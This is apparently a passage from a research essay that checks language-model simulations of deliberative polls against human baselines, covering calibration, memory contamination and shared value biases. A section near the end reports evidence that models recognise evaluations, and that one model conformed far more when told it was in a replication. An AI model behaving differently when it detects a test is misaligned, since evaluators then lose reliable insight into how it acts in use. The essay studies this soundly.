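The Shin-Kori result was national news, so models could have seen it in training. When Jang and colleagues asked them directly without a persona, all six correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming construction. A simulation could score well by recalling the result, and the score would not show how well it would do on a new question.

To check, the researchers repeated the simulation with a made-up plant, "Garam units 1 and 2". They removed the date and replaced the local place names, but kept the arguments and figures. This brought no model's final share more than two points closer to the panel's, and it moved three models' shares further away. GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, Claude-Haiku's from 36.9% to 20.3% and GPT-6-sol's from 44.2% to 37.3%.

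Memory of the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the simulations failed. If it had any effect, it probably helped, since the average final share was 41.5% with the real name and 33.6% with the invented one. Even with the invented name, the briefing still said that construction was 28.8% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won. A model could have recognised the case from those figures, so the error without any memory might be larger still.

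Jang and colleagues then tested how much the source of an argument affects agents' opinions. After the briefing, each agent read a statement against its own position and answered the survey again. The statement stayed the same, but the source named on its label varied. The table shows the percentage of agents that switched sides.

| Model | Another participant | An expert | No label | Agent's own last turn |
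|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

On every model, an argument was less effective when attributed to a fellow participant than when given no source. Attributing it to an expert also made it less effective, which is odder. Both sources are supposed to matter in a deliberative poll. Agents nearly always followed a statement labeled as their own, much as they held to a starting position that the prompt restated, and it is hard to call that persuasion. If agents responded mainly to the label, they would have given a peer's good argument the same weight as a bad one, but the experiment used one statement per agent, so it can't separate the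 effect of the label from that of the argument's quality.

### Five models on partisan hostility

To simulate America in One Room, Wali and Tayyab gave each persona 13 of a real participant's attributes, including party, race, income and state. They didn't show personas their first answers when polling them again after the briefing. They used 72 of the survey's 107 items, excluding, for example, tests of political knowledge.

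Five of the items are about supporters of the other party. Participants rated statements such as "They just don't know enough" from 0 to 10, and a higher average is meant to indicate more hostility.

| | Personas | Average change after briefing | Wali and Tayyab's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | Overshoot |
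| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

People became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, three models' personas became less hostile by five to seven times as much as people did, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab ran these older models in December 2025 and January 2026. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions. The other four models answered 20, and Claude, Llama and DeepSeek did so with only 100 personas, so their figures are less certain.

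The size of the overshoot also depends on a scoring choice. One of the five statements is charitable: the other side has good reasons, but there are better ones against it. Real participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01, so they became more generous, but the average counts this as a rise in hostility. Reversing the scale for this item makes the average change −0.62 for humans and −1.31 for Gemini, so Gemini's change is about twice the human one instead of about six and a half times. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from the human participants, at +0.53.

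Other evidence suggests that models change their answers too readily. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and chatbots with opposing views talked to each other. Compared with a control group that only read statements, the people's opinions shifted by 0.12 points on average, which could be chance, and the chatbots' opinions shifted by 1.20. People also mostly keep their views after reading a short text. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their view on a topic such as universal basic income, read three comments and rated it again, and the comments barely changed the overall spread of opinion.

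GPT-5.1's reversal appeared in all three political groups, so it wasn't a lean towards one party. Democratic personas became more hostile by 0.37, Republican ones by 0.41 and independents by 0.69, while real members of each group softened. The simulations seem to rest on an assumption that people who read about politics end up disliking their opponents more. This assumption is part of the value imprint in the broad sense, because it comes from the model and changes the outcome, but a questionnaire about the model's political opinions would not detect it.

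Wali and Tayyab call the pattern "self-sycophancy", in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. Their best evidence comes from questions that name the party. GPT-5.1's partisans became more hostile to the opposing party (+0.24) and much less hostile to their own (−1.09). Gemini's softened towards the opposing party (−0.34) and became more critical of their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab describe this as a stereotype of favouring one's own side, but a rise on mostly negative statements about one's own party looks more like the reverse, so that description fits GPT-5.1 better than Gemini. Wali and Tayyab also acknowledge that answers alone can't distinguish a stereotype from some other association the model learned in training.

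Averages can make a model look more accurate than it is here too. DeepSeek's +0.02 was the closest of the five to the human −0.21, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But 97% of its answers moved by less than one point, compared with about a quarter of the real participants' answers. On the four hostile statements, real participants' average rating fell from 6.8 to 6.3, while that of GPT-5.1's personas rose from 5.5 to 6.1. A comparison of final ratings alone would rank GPT-5.1 above Gemini, whose personas fell from 6.6 to 5.0, even though GPT-5.1's personas moved in the wrong direction.

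### A briefing about pasta

A model might change its answers just because the second prompt contains more text. Wali and Tayyab tested this by replacing the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They ran all 526 personas on GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

With the irrelevant articles, hostility fell by 0.75 on both models. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared, and Wali and Tayyab conclude that the political content triggers it. That seems right, since the model gave softer answers whenever the text had nothing to do with politics.

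The control has another implication, which they don't draw out. On their scoring, reading about pasta softened the personas more than three times as much as a weekend of deliberation softened people. Part of any change between the first and second poll therefore has nothing to do with the briefing. Subtracting the 0.75 gives a rough estimate of what the political content did:

- for GPT-5.1, +0.50 − (−0.75) = +1.25
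- for Gemini, −1.36 − (−0.75) = −0.61

GPT-5.1's reversal looks worse after this adjustment, and Gemini's overshoot falls from six and a half times the human change to about three times. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add together, which nobody has tested. Still, the control is easy to run, and without it, an opinion change measured in a simulation could be the effect of a longer prompt.

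### What a model swap would have found

Without the human data, a team that only swapped models would have reached very different conclusions about the two polls. In the American poll, the standard deviation of the five changes was 0.87, four times the human change, so the team would have seen that the choice of model mattered. In the Korean poll, the final shares had converged and all six models had the same majority, so comparing their verdicts would have reassured the team.

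Even in the American case, swapping models would only have revealed a problem, without showing which estimate was right. Gemini, Claude and Llama agreed fairly closely, and a team that followed the majority of its models would have chosen an estimate of the effect at least five times too large by Wali and Tayyab's scoring.

The studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the contrast. The American test measured change in feelings towards political opponents, while the Korean test is usually judged by its final result on a policy. The simulated Americans only read a briefing, while the Korean agents also debated for three rounds. The two studies have no model in common. But the choice of measure seems to explain much of the contrast, because the same six Korean simulations differ widely in the amount of opinion change yet reach the same final result. A team without human data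 should compare models on both the amount of change and the final result.

### Correcting later simulations with the measured gap

Once a team has measured how far a simulation was from a real poll, it might subtract that error from the next one. Wali and Tayyab's protocol includes a version of this idea:

1. Run a small deliberative poll on the subject of interest.
2. Simulate matching personas with the same briefing.
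3. Compare the changes. If the model reverses on questions about identity, don't use it. If it overshoots, scale its changes down by a factor estimated from the poll.
4. Check questions about identity separately from questions about policy, because a model can do well on average and fail on the questions that matter most.

The scaling factor in the third step would be

k = change among people / change among personas

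On the hostility questions, the human change was −0.21 and Gemini's was −1.36, so k is 0.15, and the team would multiply Gemini's later changes by that. Reversing the coding of the charitable item, one of the five questions, makes k 0.47, about three times as large. The wording matters just as much. When the question named the other party and left independents out, Gemini's change was −0.34. Multiplying that by 0.15 gives −0.05, about a quarter of the human change on the original questions.

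Scaling also fails for the other kinds of error. GPT-5.1's scaling factor would be −0.42, which would reverse every later change, including those on the 35 of 47 policy questions where Wali and Tayyab found no reversal. DeepSeek's would be about −10, which would mostly magnify noise.

When the result is a level of support, as in the Korean poll, the equivalent correction is to add back the points by which the simulation fell short. The invented plant, Garam, allows a rough test of this. The Shin-Kori run serves as the calibration and the Garam run as the new question, assuming that a real public would reach 59.2% whatever the plant is called. GPT-6-sol fell short by 15.0 points on Shin-Kori, so its Garam result of 37.3% becomes 52.3%.

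| Model | Result for invented plant | Points added back | Corrected result | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 37.3 | 15.0 | 52.3 | −6.9 |
| GPT-6-luna | 18.7 | 14.2 | 32.9 | −26.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0 | 10.1 | 61.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 59.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 20.3 | 22.3 | 42.6 | −16.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.2 | 16.2 | 59.4 | +0.2 |

The correction works almost perfectly for three models but leaves GPT-6-luna off by 26 points. Both runs used the same arguments and agent profiles, and the only difference was that one omitted the names and the date. A truly new question would differ much more, and the team would have no way of knowing whether the correction worked for its model.

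Changing the prompt is no more dependable. Wali and Tayyab let personas read one another's responses before answering. This helped GPT-5.1, reducing the share of hostility questions on which it reversed from 80% to 20% and its average change from +0.50 to +0.17. But it raised Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 times the human change to 18 times, which would be almost four points on the ten-point scale. Asking Gemini to reason step by step, or putting the persona before the briefing, removed its reversals but left its overshoot above five times the human change. Removing the party label gave the smallest overshoot, at 4.3 times. A team needs human data to find out which way its model fails before it can choose a fix.

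Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why these attempts are fragile. Checking a model against people in one setting and then trusting it in another, which they call "validate-then-simulate", does not rule out systematic error in the second setting. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model that produces such false effects would still pass a check limited to questions on which people changed their opinions. Their alternative is statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with a sample of human answers to the same question.

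### Correcting with people who answer the same question

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested calibration on ordinary surveys. A model answers for a large number N of people, and a small number n of real people answer too. The model also produces an answer for each of those n, which shows how far it is off for that person. The corrected estimate is

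λ × (average of the N simulated answers) + average over the n people of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose the model puts support for a policy at 44% across the whole population. Among 100 real people, it predicts 42% support, but the actual figure is 59%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 44 + (59 − 42) = 61%. With λ = 0, it is the real people's 59%. With λ = 0.2, it is 59.4%.

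Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on three US survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, using 100 human answers per question and four ways of simulating answers. The simulated answers' average error was 35 to 86% of the true value without correction, and 3 to 5% with correction and a well-chosen λ. When they set λ to 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone.

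Most of that success comes from the people. On average the simulated answers improved precision by only 1 to 7%, depending on the method, so 100 real answers plus a large simulated sample were worth about as much as 101 to 107 real answers. The formula explains why. If N is very large and λ is at its best value, the estimate is as precise as a survey of

n / (1 − ρ²)

real people, where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and the answers that the same individuals gave. To halve the number of people needed, ρ² would have to be 0.5, so ρ would have to be about 0.71. Personas that give nearly the same answer as everyone else of their age and region are unlikely to come close to that.

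Correcting a simulated deliberation takes more work than correcting a simulated survey, because the n people would have to deliberate on the question. The correction applies only to that question, so every new question would need a new mini-public. The members of a group also influence one another, so 100 people in ten groups would provide less independent information than 100 separate survey answers. The correction fixes only the final percentage, and Krsteski and colleagues point out that the simulated responses stay as biased as before. This matters for a scheme like Leike's, where users would read the debate and might act on its arguments.

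The remaining option is to train the model on recorded human behaviour, as Leike suggested, and hope that the improvement carries over to new questions. There is some evidence that it can. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes two models trained on about 2.9 million survey and experiment responses. Their errors on experiments they hadn't seen were 26% and 30% lower than a general-purpose model's. The evidence closest to deliberation comes from *DEBATE* (2025), which collected the messages and private opinions of 2,788 Americans in 697 discussion groups on 107 topics. Groups of agents on models that hadn't been trained on these discussions converged far more than the human groups. Training three small models on the discussions reduced the excess convergence, even on topics absent from the training data, but the agents still differed from people in how they changed their opinions. A team that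 trains a model this way would need to hold back some real deliberations on subjects unlike those in the training data, and score the model on both the change in opinion and the final opinions.

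## What a human baseline can and cannot establish

A human baseline gives the figure a simulation should have reached, but that figure is itself a measurement and can change a great deal depending on how researchers count people.

### Counting the people who say nothing

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language-model agents to replay 100 recorded text chats in which groups of two to seven people discussed a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each card in the puzzle has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and players say which of the visible cards they would turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right answer is to turn over every vowel and every odd number, and only about 11% of participants gave it before the discussion.

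An agent simulated each participant and received the cards, the rule and that person's opening answer. Without the opening answers, the agents would have agreed because current models solve the puzzle far more often than people do. The agents ran on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode that works through a problem at length before answering. Shao tuned the set-up on 400 other groups and registered the analysis plan before running these 100.

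The main measure was full agreement, meaning that every member of a group ended with the same set of cards. The table shows how often the human groups reached it under four ways of counting, and how far the agents exceeded each figure. The gaps in the third row are the agents' overall rates (86.0% and 96.0%) minus the human rates.

| Whose final answers count | Groups | Human groups in full agreement | Chat mode's excess | Reasoning mode's excess |
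|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded answer | 100 | 24.0% | +62.0 | +72.0 |
| Answers that people submitted | 98 | 52.0% | +34.0 | +43.9 |
| People who posted at least once | 100 | 57.0% | +29.0 | +39.0 |
| Everyone's, in groups where all posted | 45 | 51.1% | +34.1 | +44.4 |

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message. The collection keeps their last recorded answer, so one person who left early is enough to break a group's agreement. Agents could also pass, but only 0.2% stayed silent throughout, and the software made all of them give a final answer. The same scoring code therefore measured different things in people and agents.

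The registered test used the first row. Shao shifted the emphasis to the last row after seeing the results. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the change made the agents look better. In the 45 groups where everybody spoke, 51.1% of human groups agreed fully, against 85.2% of chat-mode groups and 95.6% of reasoning-mode groups. Those 45 groups averaged 3.2 members, against 4.4 in the others, so the gap may be a different size in larger groups.

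Other scoring choices matter as much. Discussion improved the scores of 41% of the human groups when answers were marked only right or wrong, and 77% when partly right answers earned partial credit.

The choice of whom to count also changes the result in deliberative polls. In the Shin-Kori panel, support for resuming construction rose by 2 points as a share of panelists who had picked a side, but by about 21 points, from 36.6% to 57.2%, as a share of the whole panel, including the undecided. A simulation in which support rose by 2 points would match the first measure almost perfectly and miss the second by a wide margin, so a team has to choose its measure before it sees the agents' results.

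### A model can decide how readily a group agrees

A model can also affect how much disagreement remains after a discussion. Shao's agents ended in agreement too often even when the discussion had a fixed length, and so did agents running on Qwen3-14B, a model from another developer.

The agents usually agreed, but not always on the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed. But the share that agreed on the right cards fell from 84.0% to 24.7%, and the share that agreed on a wrong set rose from 12.0% to 74.0%. On the original puzzle, 11% of the human groups agreed on the right answer and 13% on a wrong one. No people tried the reworded version, which Shao concedes is less natural, so they might have done badly on it too.

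The excess agreement had different sources in the two modes. In a control run where agents couldn't see one another's messages, much like a sealed monologue, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so those agents had mostly been giving way to each other. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91.0%, because the model reached the same answer from almost any starting point.

This matters for Leike's proposal, in which one option is to let simulated citizens talk until they compromise. If the agents nearly always agree, the system will give a verdict on questions where real citizens would have stayed divided, and the user will never learn that a minority would have disagreed.

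There may be no single correction for a model's agreeableness. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups. Students with and without experience of job-hunting began with different opinions, and discussion closed about three quarters of the gap between them. Agents closed only about a third as much of the gap as the students did. Restating the agents' opinions in the prompt at every turn brought them closer to the students. Five groups and one run per set-up are weak evidence, and the much larger *DEBATE* study found that agents converged too much on matters of opinion. Still, a team that measured its model's agreeableness on a puzzle would be guessing if it applied that figure to an ethical question.

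### One panel is one draw

A different panel of 471 South Koreans would not have reached exactly the same result. The standard error for a share near 59% in a panel of that size is about 2.3 points, so two panels drawn from the same public could differ by six points.

That is still precise enough to reject all six of Jang and colleagues' simulations, which were off by at least ten points, but it is much less useful for confirming that a simulation within three points is accurate.

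One way to allow for this is to measure how well people reproduce their own results. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues built agents from long interviews with 1,000 people. The agents matched those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. For a deliberation, researchers could convene a second panel on the same question, and its distance from the first would show how close a simulation could reasonably come.

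Sampling error doesn't include the effects of the moderators, experts and format, because a second panel at the same event would share them. Researchers can vary these conditions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments that separate the parts of the deliberative-poll treatment.

A poll also covers only one question, so matching it doesn't establish that the simulation is accurate on others. Hullman and colleagues describe a remedy, which Manning and Horton have used on economic games. The team first lists every question it wants to simulate. It then draws a random sample of them, collects human answers to that sample, and uses the simulation's accuracy on the sample to estimate its accuracy on the whole list. If the team also adjusts its prompts, it has to use a separate part of the sample to do so.

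Leike's scheme suits this method because its list could be a fixed collection of contested chatbot requests. If the team drew 20 requests, convened a real mini-public on each, and found that the simulation reached the same verdict on 18, the estimated accuracy would be 90%, with a 95% range from about 70% to 97%. Each mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so this imprecise estimate would cost several million and apply only to requests from that list.

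### Giving people and agents the same treatment

When a simulation's results differ from its human baseline, the cause may be a difference in treatment rather than the model. In the Shin-Kori simulation, for example, two short summaries replaced the sourcebook and forum. Shao's comparison is closer because the people also typed their messages, and the simulation's cap of 25 messages per discussion matches the human median.

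A team could make the comparison fairer by giving people the same short exercise as the agents. A few hundred volunteers might read the same two summaries and exchange three rounds of short messages. This would be cheap, and it would fairly test whether agents respond to this material as people do. But few people would want to govern a chatbot by what citizens conclude after reading two paragraphs, and a good result would still leave open whether agents respond as people do in real mini-publics.

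The other way to close the gap is to give the agents the full sourcebook, the lectures and the chance to question experts. This is harder to build and still leaves out any effect that spending three days in the same building has on people.

Comparing differences between treatments may be more informative than comparing final percentages. Some people would only read the briefing and others would also discuss it, and the simulation would have to reproduce the difference that discussion made. A simulation that reacts too strongly to the briefing and then drifts back during the discussion can match a final percentage by luck, but it is less likely to get each step right that way.

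### Results the model may have read about

A model can match a famous result by remembering it. Jang and colleagues renamed the reactors and showed that memory wasn't why their simulations failed, but memory could still explain a match in another simulation.

Researchers have two direct ways to check for contamination. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model the reference to a published paper and its main claim, but none of the data, and asked for the size of the effect. It flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. *CogGym* (2026) showed models the anonymised materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title, authors and year of each paper. Both methods detect only what a model can state when asked.

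Changing the details of the case, as Jang and colleagues did, catches more. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran classic psychology experiments on language models. One was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along with them. The prompt named the experiment and described the agent as someone who values harmony. Under those conditions Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group 46.2% of the time. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, the rate fell to 3.8%. A team that had run only the textbook version might have reported a successful replication. (The Llama models sometimes misread the symbols even when they answered alone, so memory may not explain the whole drop.)

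A model can't recall a particular result for an invented case, but it may still know what kind of result to expect, as Bose's test of framing suggests. People tend to choose a sure option when a prompt describes the outcomes as gains and a gamble when it describes them as losses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed almost no such tendency when the prompt didn't name the effect. When the prompt did, the model's choices differed between the two wordings by 62 percentage points on the textbook scenario and 79 on an invented one, compared with about 50 for people. If the model were only repeating a remembered figure, the difference should have been larger on the textbook scenario. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase on the invented one might be due to its wording.

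In the well-known story about deliberative polls, partisans soften once they meet and talk. A model that recognises the format could reproduce that story on a question it has never seen. This might explain part of the overshoot that Wali and Tayyab found in three of their five models, though nobody has tested it. An easy check would be to run the simulation with and without phrases that identify the exercise as a deliberative poll.

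The cleanest solution is to run the simulation before the human panel meets, on a model whose training has already ended, and to publish the prediction. The panel's results then cannot have been in the training data. Few researchers do anything like this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. If the team wants to know only about a fixed list of questions, random sampling from that list also works, because remembered questions will on average make up the same share of the sample as of the list.

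### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently when researchers compare it with people than it does in use. Bose's conformity results show how large this shift can be. With no persona and no mention of Asch, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group's wrong answer on the original task. When the prompt said that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, it followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes after writing down the correct answer. The replication label had little effect on two Llama models, whose rates stayed close to zero. The label may have worked as an instruction, so the result doesn't prove that gpt-oss-120B recognized a test on its own.

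Current models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each closed-model company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

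Models can recognise a test without acting on it, and the evidence that they do act on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than one percent in how often they complied with requests. In another study, models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. These studies mostly concern safety tests, so they may be weak evidence about role-play, where Bose found that a single sentence moved one model from 0% to 83%.

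Making the test resemble real use helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted evaluations of GPT-5.2 with evaluations that imitated its actual use. On all three measures of test recognition, the imitations came within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, much closer than the handcrafted evaluations did.

Checks are easier to disguise in simulated deliberation because the model plays a part in both the check and the real run. A team can use the same prompt for both and mix the questions with known human answers in with the others. The model could then recognise a check only from the question itself, which is another reason to use little-known questions rather than landmark polls like Shin-Kori.

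### Baselines from people who used AI

Chatbots may have written some of the answers in a human baseline. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy on two paid survey platforms in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs to estimate how many people had used a chatbot for at least one written answer. The estimated share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The true figures are unknown because these signs are indirect and don't distinguish people who only polished their grammar with a chatbot from people who never read the question.

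If chatbots wrote part of a baseline, a simulation will match it more easily, and the value imprint will look smaller than it is. Shin-Kori and America in One Room took place in 2017 and 2019, before chatbots were common, but they are also the polls most likely to appear in models' training data. A new poll avoids that problem but has to guard against AI use.

Researchers can guard against participants using AI. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use it appeared to do so. When people meet in person, organisers can watch them.

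Leike's design makes this harder, because participants are supposed to work with AI. AI systems would research each question, write a balanced account of it, and act as impartial facilitators who help participants understand one another, so that AI does the intellectual labour and people supply the values. But an assistant that selects the facts can push participants towards its own leanings, and the recorded human verdict would then reflect those leanings too. Comparing the simulation with that verdict would not reveal any leanings they share. To check for this, the team could have some groups deliberate without assistants, or with assistants from another developer, and see whether their verdicts differ.

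### No baseline for idealised deliberation

With enough money, a team could reduce all of these problems, but it still couldn't get a human baseline for extrapolated volition. Extrapolated volition concerns what people would want with far more knowledge and time than anybody has had, and no group has deliberated under those conditions.

Random sampling supports conclusions only about cases the team could have drawn, and no team can observe an idealised deliberation. If a model's simulations closely match ordinary polls, researchers can therefore only assume that the match extends to idealised deliberations.

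The objection that a language model only produces likely text is strongest here. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment: Do What I Would Have Wanted You to Do*, a commenter gave the example of blueprints for a working fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build one, so any blueprints on the internet are fictional or wrong. The same is true of any text about what humanity would conclude after a thousand years of thought, and recorded deliberations contain no examples of such conclusions either.

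Leike mostly avoids this problem because his system represents people as they are, but he notes that it can be checked against reality only where the personas match real people who can actually deliberate. He also considers it a strength that the system can simulate citizens who don't exist, such as an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes Greg Egan's novels. Nobody can check what such a citizen contributes, and the same would be true of Leike's longer-term idea of replacing each simulated participant with an AI that is much smarter than a person but shares that person's values.

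A team could approach the ideal in steps, checking the simulation against people who deliberate for an afternoon, then a weekend, then several months, with better information each time. If the error stays small as the deliberations improve, the simulation may also be accurate for deliberations better than any the team tested.

This is worth doing, and a growing error would be a clear warning. A steady error is weaker evidence, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that real panels deliberate for 1, 10 and 100 hours, and that the simulated share in favour of a policy falls short of theirs by 4, 5 and 6 points. The shortfall grows by one point with each tenfold increase, so a straight line predicts 8 points at 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If each measured shortfall has a standard error of 2.3 points, as with a panel the size of Shin-Kori's, the standard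 error of the prediction is

2.3 × √(1/3 + (4 − 1)²/2) ≈ 5.1 points

Here 4 is the number of tenfold steps from one hour to 10,000, 1 is the average number of steps for the three panels, and 2 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 95% range for the shortfall runs from about −2 to 18 points, which is wide enough to include both an excellent simulation and a useless one. If the true error were the same on every question, testing 20 questions at each length would narrow the range to run from 6 to 10 points, but this would require 60 panels and cost more than ten million dollars.

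All of this assumes that the line stays straight beyond 100 hours, which the data can't confirm. Shao's agents agreed too much on a puzzle and too little on an ethical question, though the evidence for the second result is very thin. The direction of an error can therefore depend on the kind of task, and very long deliberation may be a different kind of task from a weekend's discussion. The Shin-Kori simulation, the closest thing we have to a series of steps, is also discouraging. The average of Jang and colleagues' six models fell further below the real panel at each stage.

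Longer deliberation is also only part of what Yudkowsky described. A team can give participants more time and better briefings, but it can't give them facts that nobody has discovered or the longer shared upbringing that his scheme assumes. People willing to give up several months differ from those willing to give up a weekend, so the team would have to recruit everyone for the long version and assign the lengths at random. Otherwise, it could mistake a difference between participants for an effect of deliberating longer.

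If the team runs two separate human panels at each length, it can see whether longer deliberation brings them closer together or drives them apart, which no simulation can show. Panels that drift apart would support the commenters who doubted that extrapolation has a definite result. In that case, there would be no single verdict to compare a simulation with.

When no human data can exist, a team can at least check whether the simulation is coherent. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three such checks in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* They had models rate how harmful various claims would be to certain groups, answering as men, as women and from a neutral or average point of view. The neutral or average rating should fall between the men's and the women's. Ratings should stay roughly the same after a minor update to the model. The men's and women's ratings should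 differ when there is good reason to expect a difference, and only then.

None of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024, passed every check. GPT-3.5's simulated men and women disagreed about how harmful plain statements such as "A circle is round" were, while GPT-4's barely differed on claims about abortion. A team simulating an idealised deliberation could add its own checks, such as whether the verdict stays the same when the arguments are presented in a different order. Failing a check would be a good reason to discard a result. But a model that consistently steered deliberations towards its own values could still pass them all.

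## Values that models from different developers share

Swapping or combining models cannot reveal c, the error they all share. On the Shin-Kori reactors, six models from four developers ended with the same majority, opposite to that of the real panel. Whether that was chance or to be expected depends on how much models from different developers lean the same way on questions of value. Several studies have compared models with surveys of real people, which gives a rough idea of the size of c.

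### American answers from Chinese models

If developers' own choices determined a model's values, Chinese and American models should differ a lot, partly because the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, which has 36 statements about concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can ever be justified. Each model answered both surveys 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, as a Chinese person, as an American and with no persona.

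Haslett and colleagues measured the similarity between two sets of ratings on a scale from −1 for opposite priorities to 1 for identical ones. They standardised the ratings first, so that a respondent wouldn't look different just for rating everything highly. The human ratings came from about 1,000 people for the moral questionnaire and 5,200 for the World Values Survey, both split fairly evenly between the two countries.

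The models resembled Americans more than Chinese people, regardless of where the models were developed. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. That comparison excludes five models that always refused some questions. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Prompting in a participant's language and assigning the participant's nationality each raised similarity on the World Values Survey by only about 0.04, while simulated deliberations rely on personas to make much larger corrections.

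The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey questions. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, perhaps because the Chinese participants varied more among themselves. The measure therefore makes almost any set of answers look slightly American. Still, every model's answers tilted toward the American ones much more than the Chinese average did, and the World Values Survey questions didn't have this problem.

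### The same lean in advice

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, examined advice instead of survey answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager, for users from ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some included a line such as "I am from India". Two other models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the rating implied by how people in the user's country answered a related World Values Survey question.

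On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's values. With c set to that average, the three models' results split as follows.

| Model | Average lean | Shared part (c) | Model's own part (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.92 | +0.76 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.89 | +0.76 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 | +0.76 | −0.30 |

If we square these as before, c accounts for about 93% of the models' average squared lean. Swapping Claude and GPT-5.4 would have shown a difference of 0.03 points, even though both were nearly a full point from the survey.

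The +0.76 depends heavily on how the audit converts survey answers. For example, it compares advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce, and a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. A different conversion would shift all three models equally, changing c but not the differences between models. The similarity between Claude and GPT-5.4 is therefore more certain than the size of the lean they share. The judges were also language models, which might share a view of what counts as individualist, and their scores correlated at only 0.575.

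The value of c also varies a lot around its average. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where all three models gave advice that was more group-minded than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models were relying on an outdated stereotype of Japan. The survey baseline may also be off, since the chosen questions make Japan more individualist than the United States. By topic, c was +1.85 on a woman's career after marriage and −0.26 on challenging a manager. This variation is another reason not to apply one question's correction to another.

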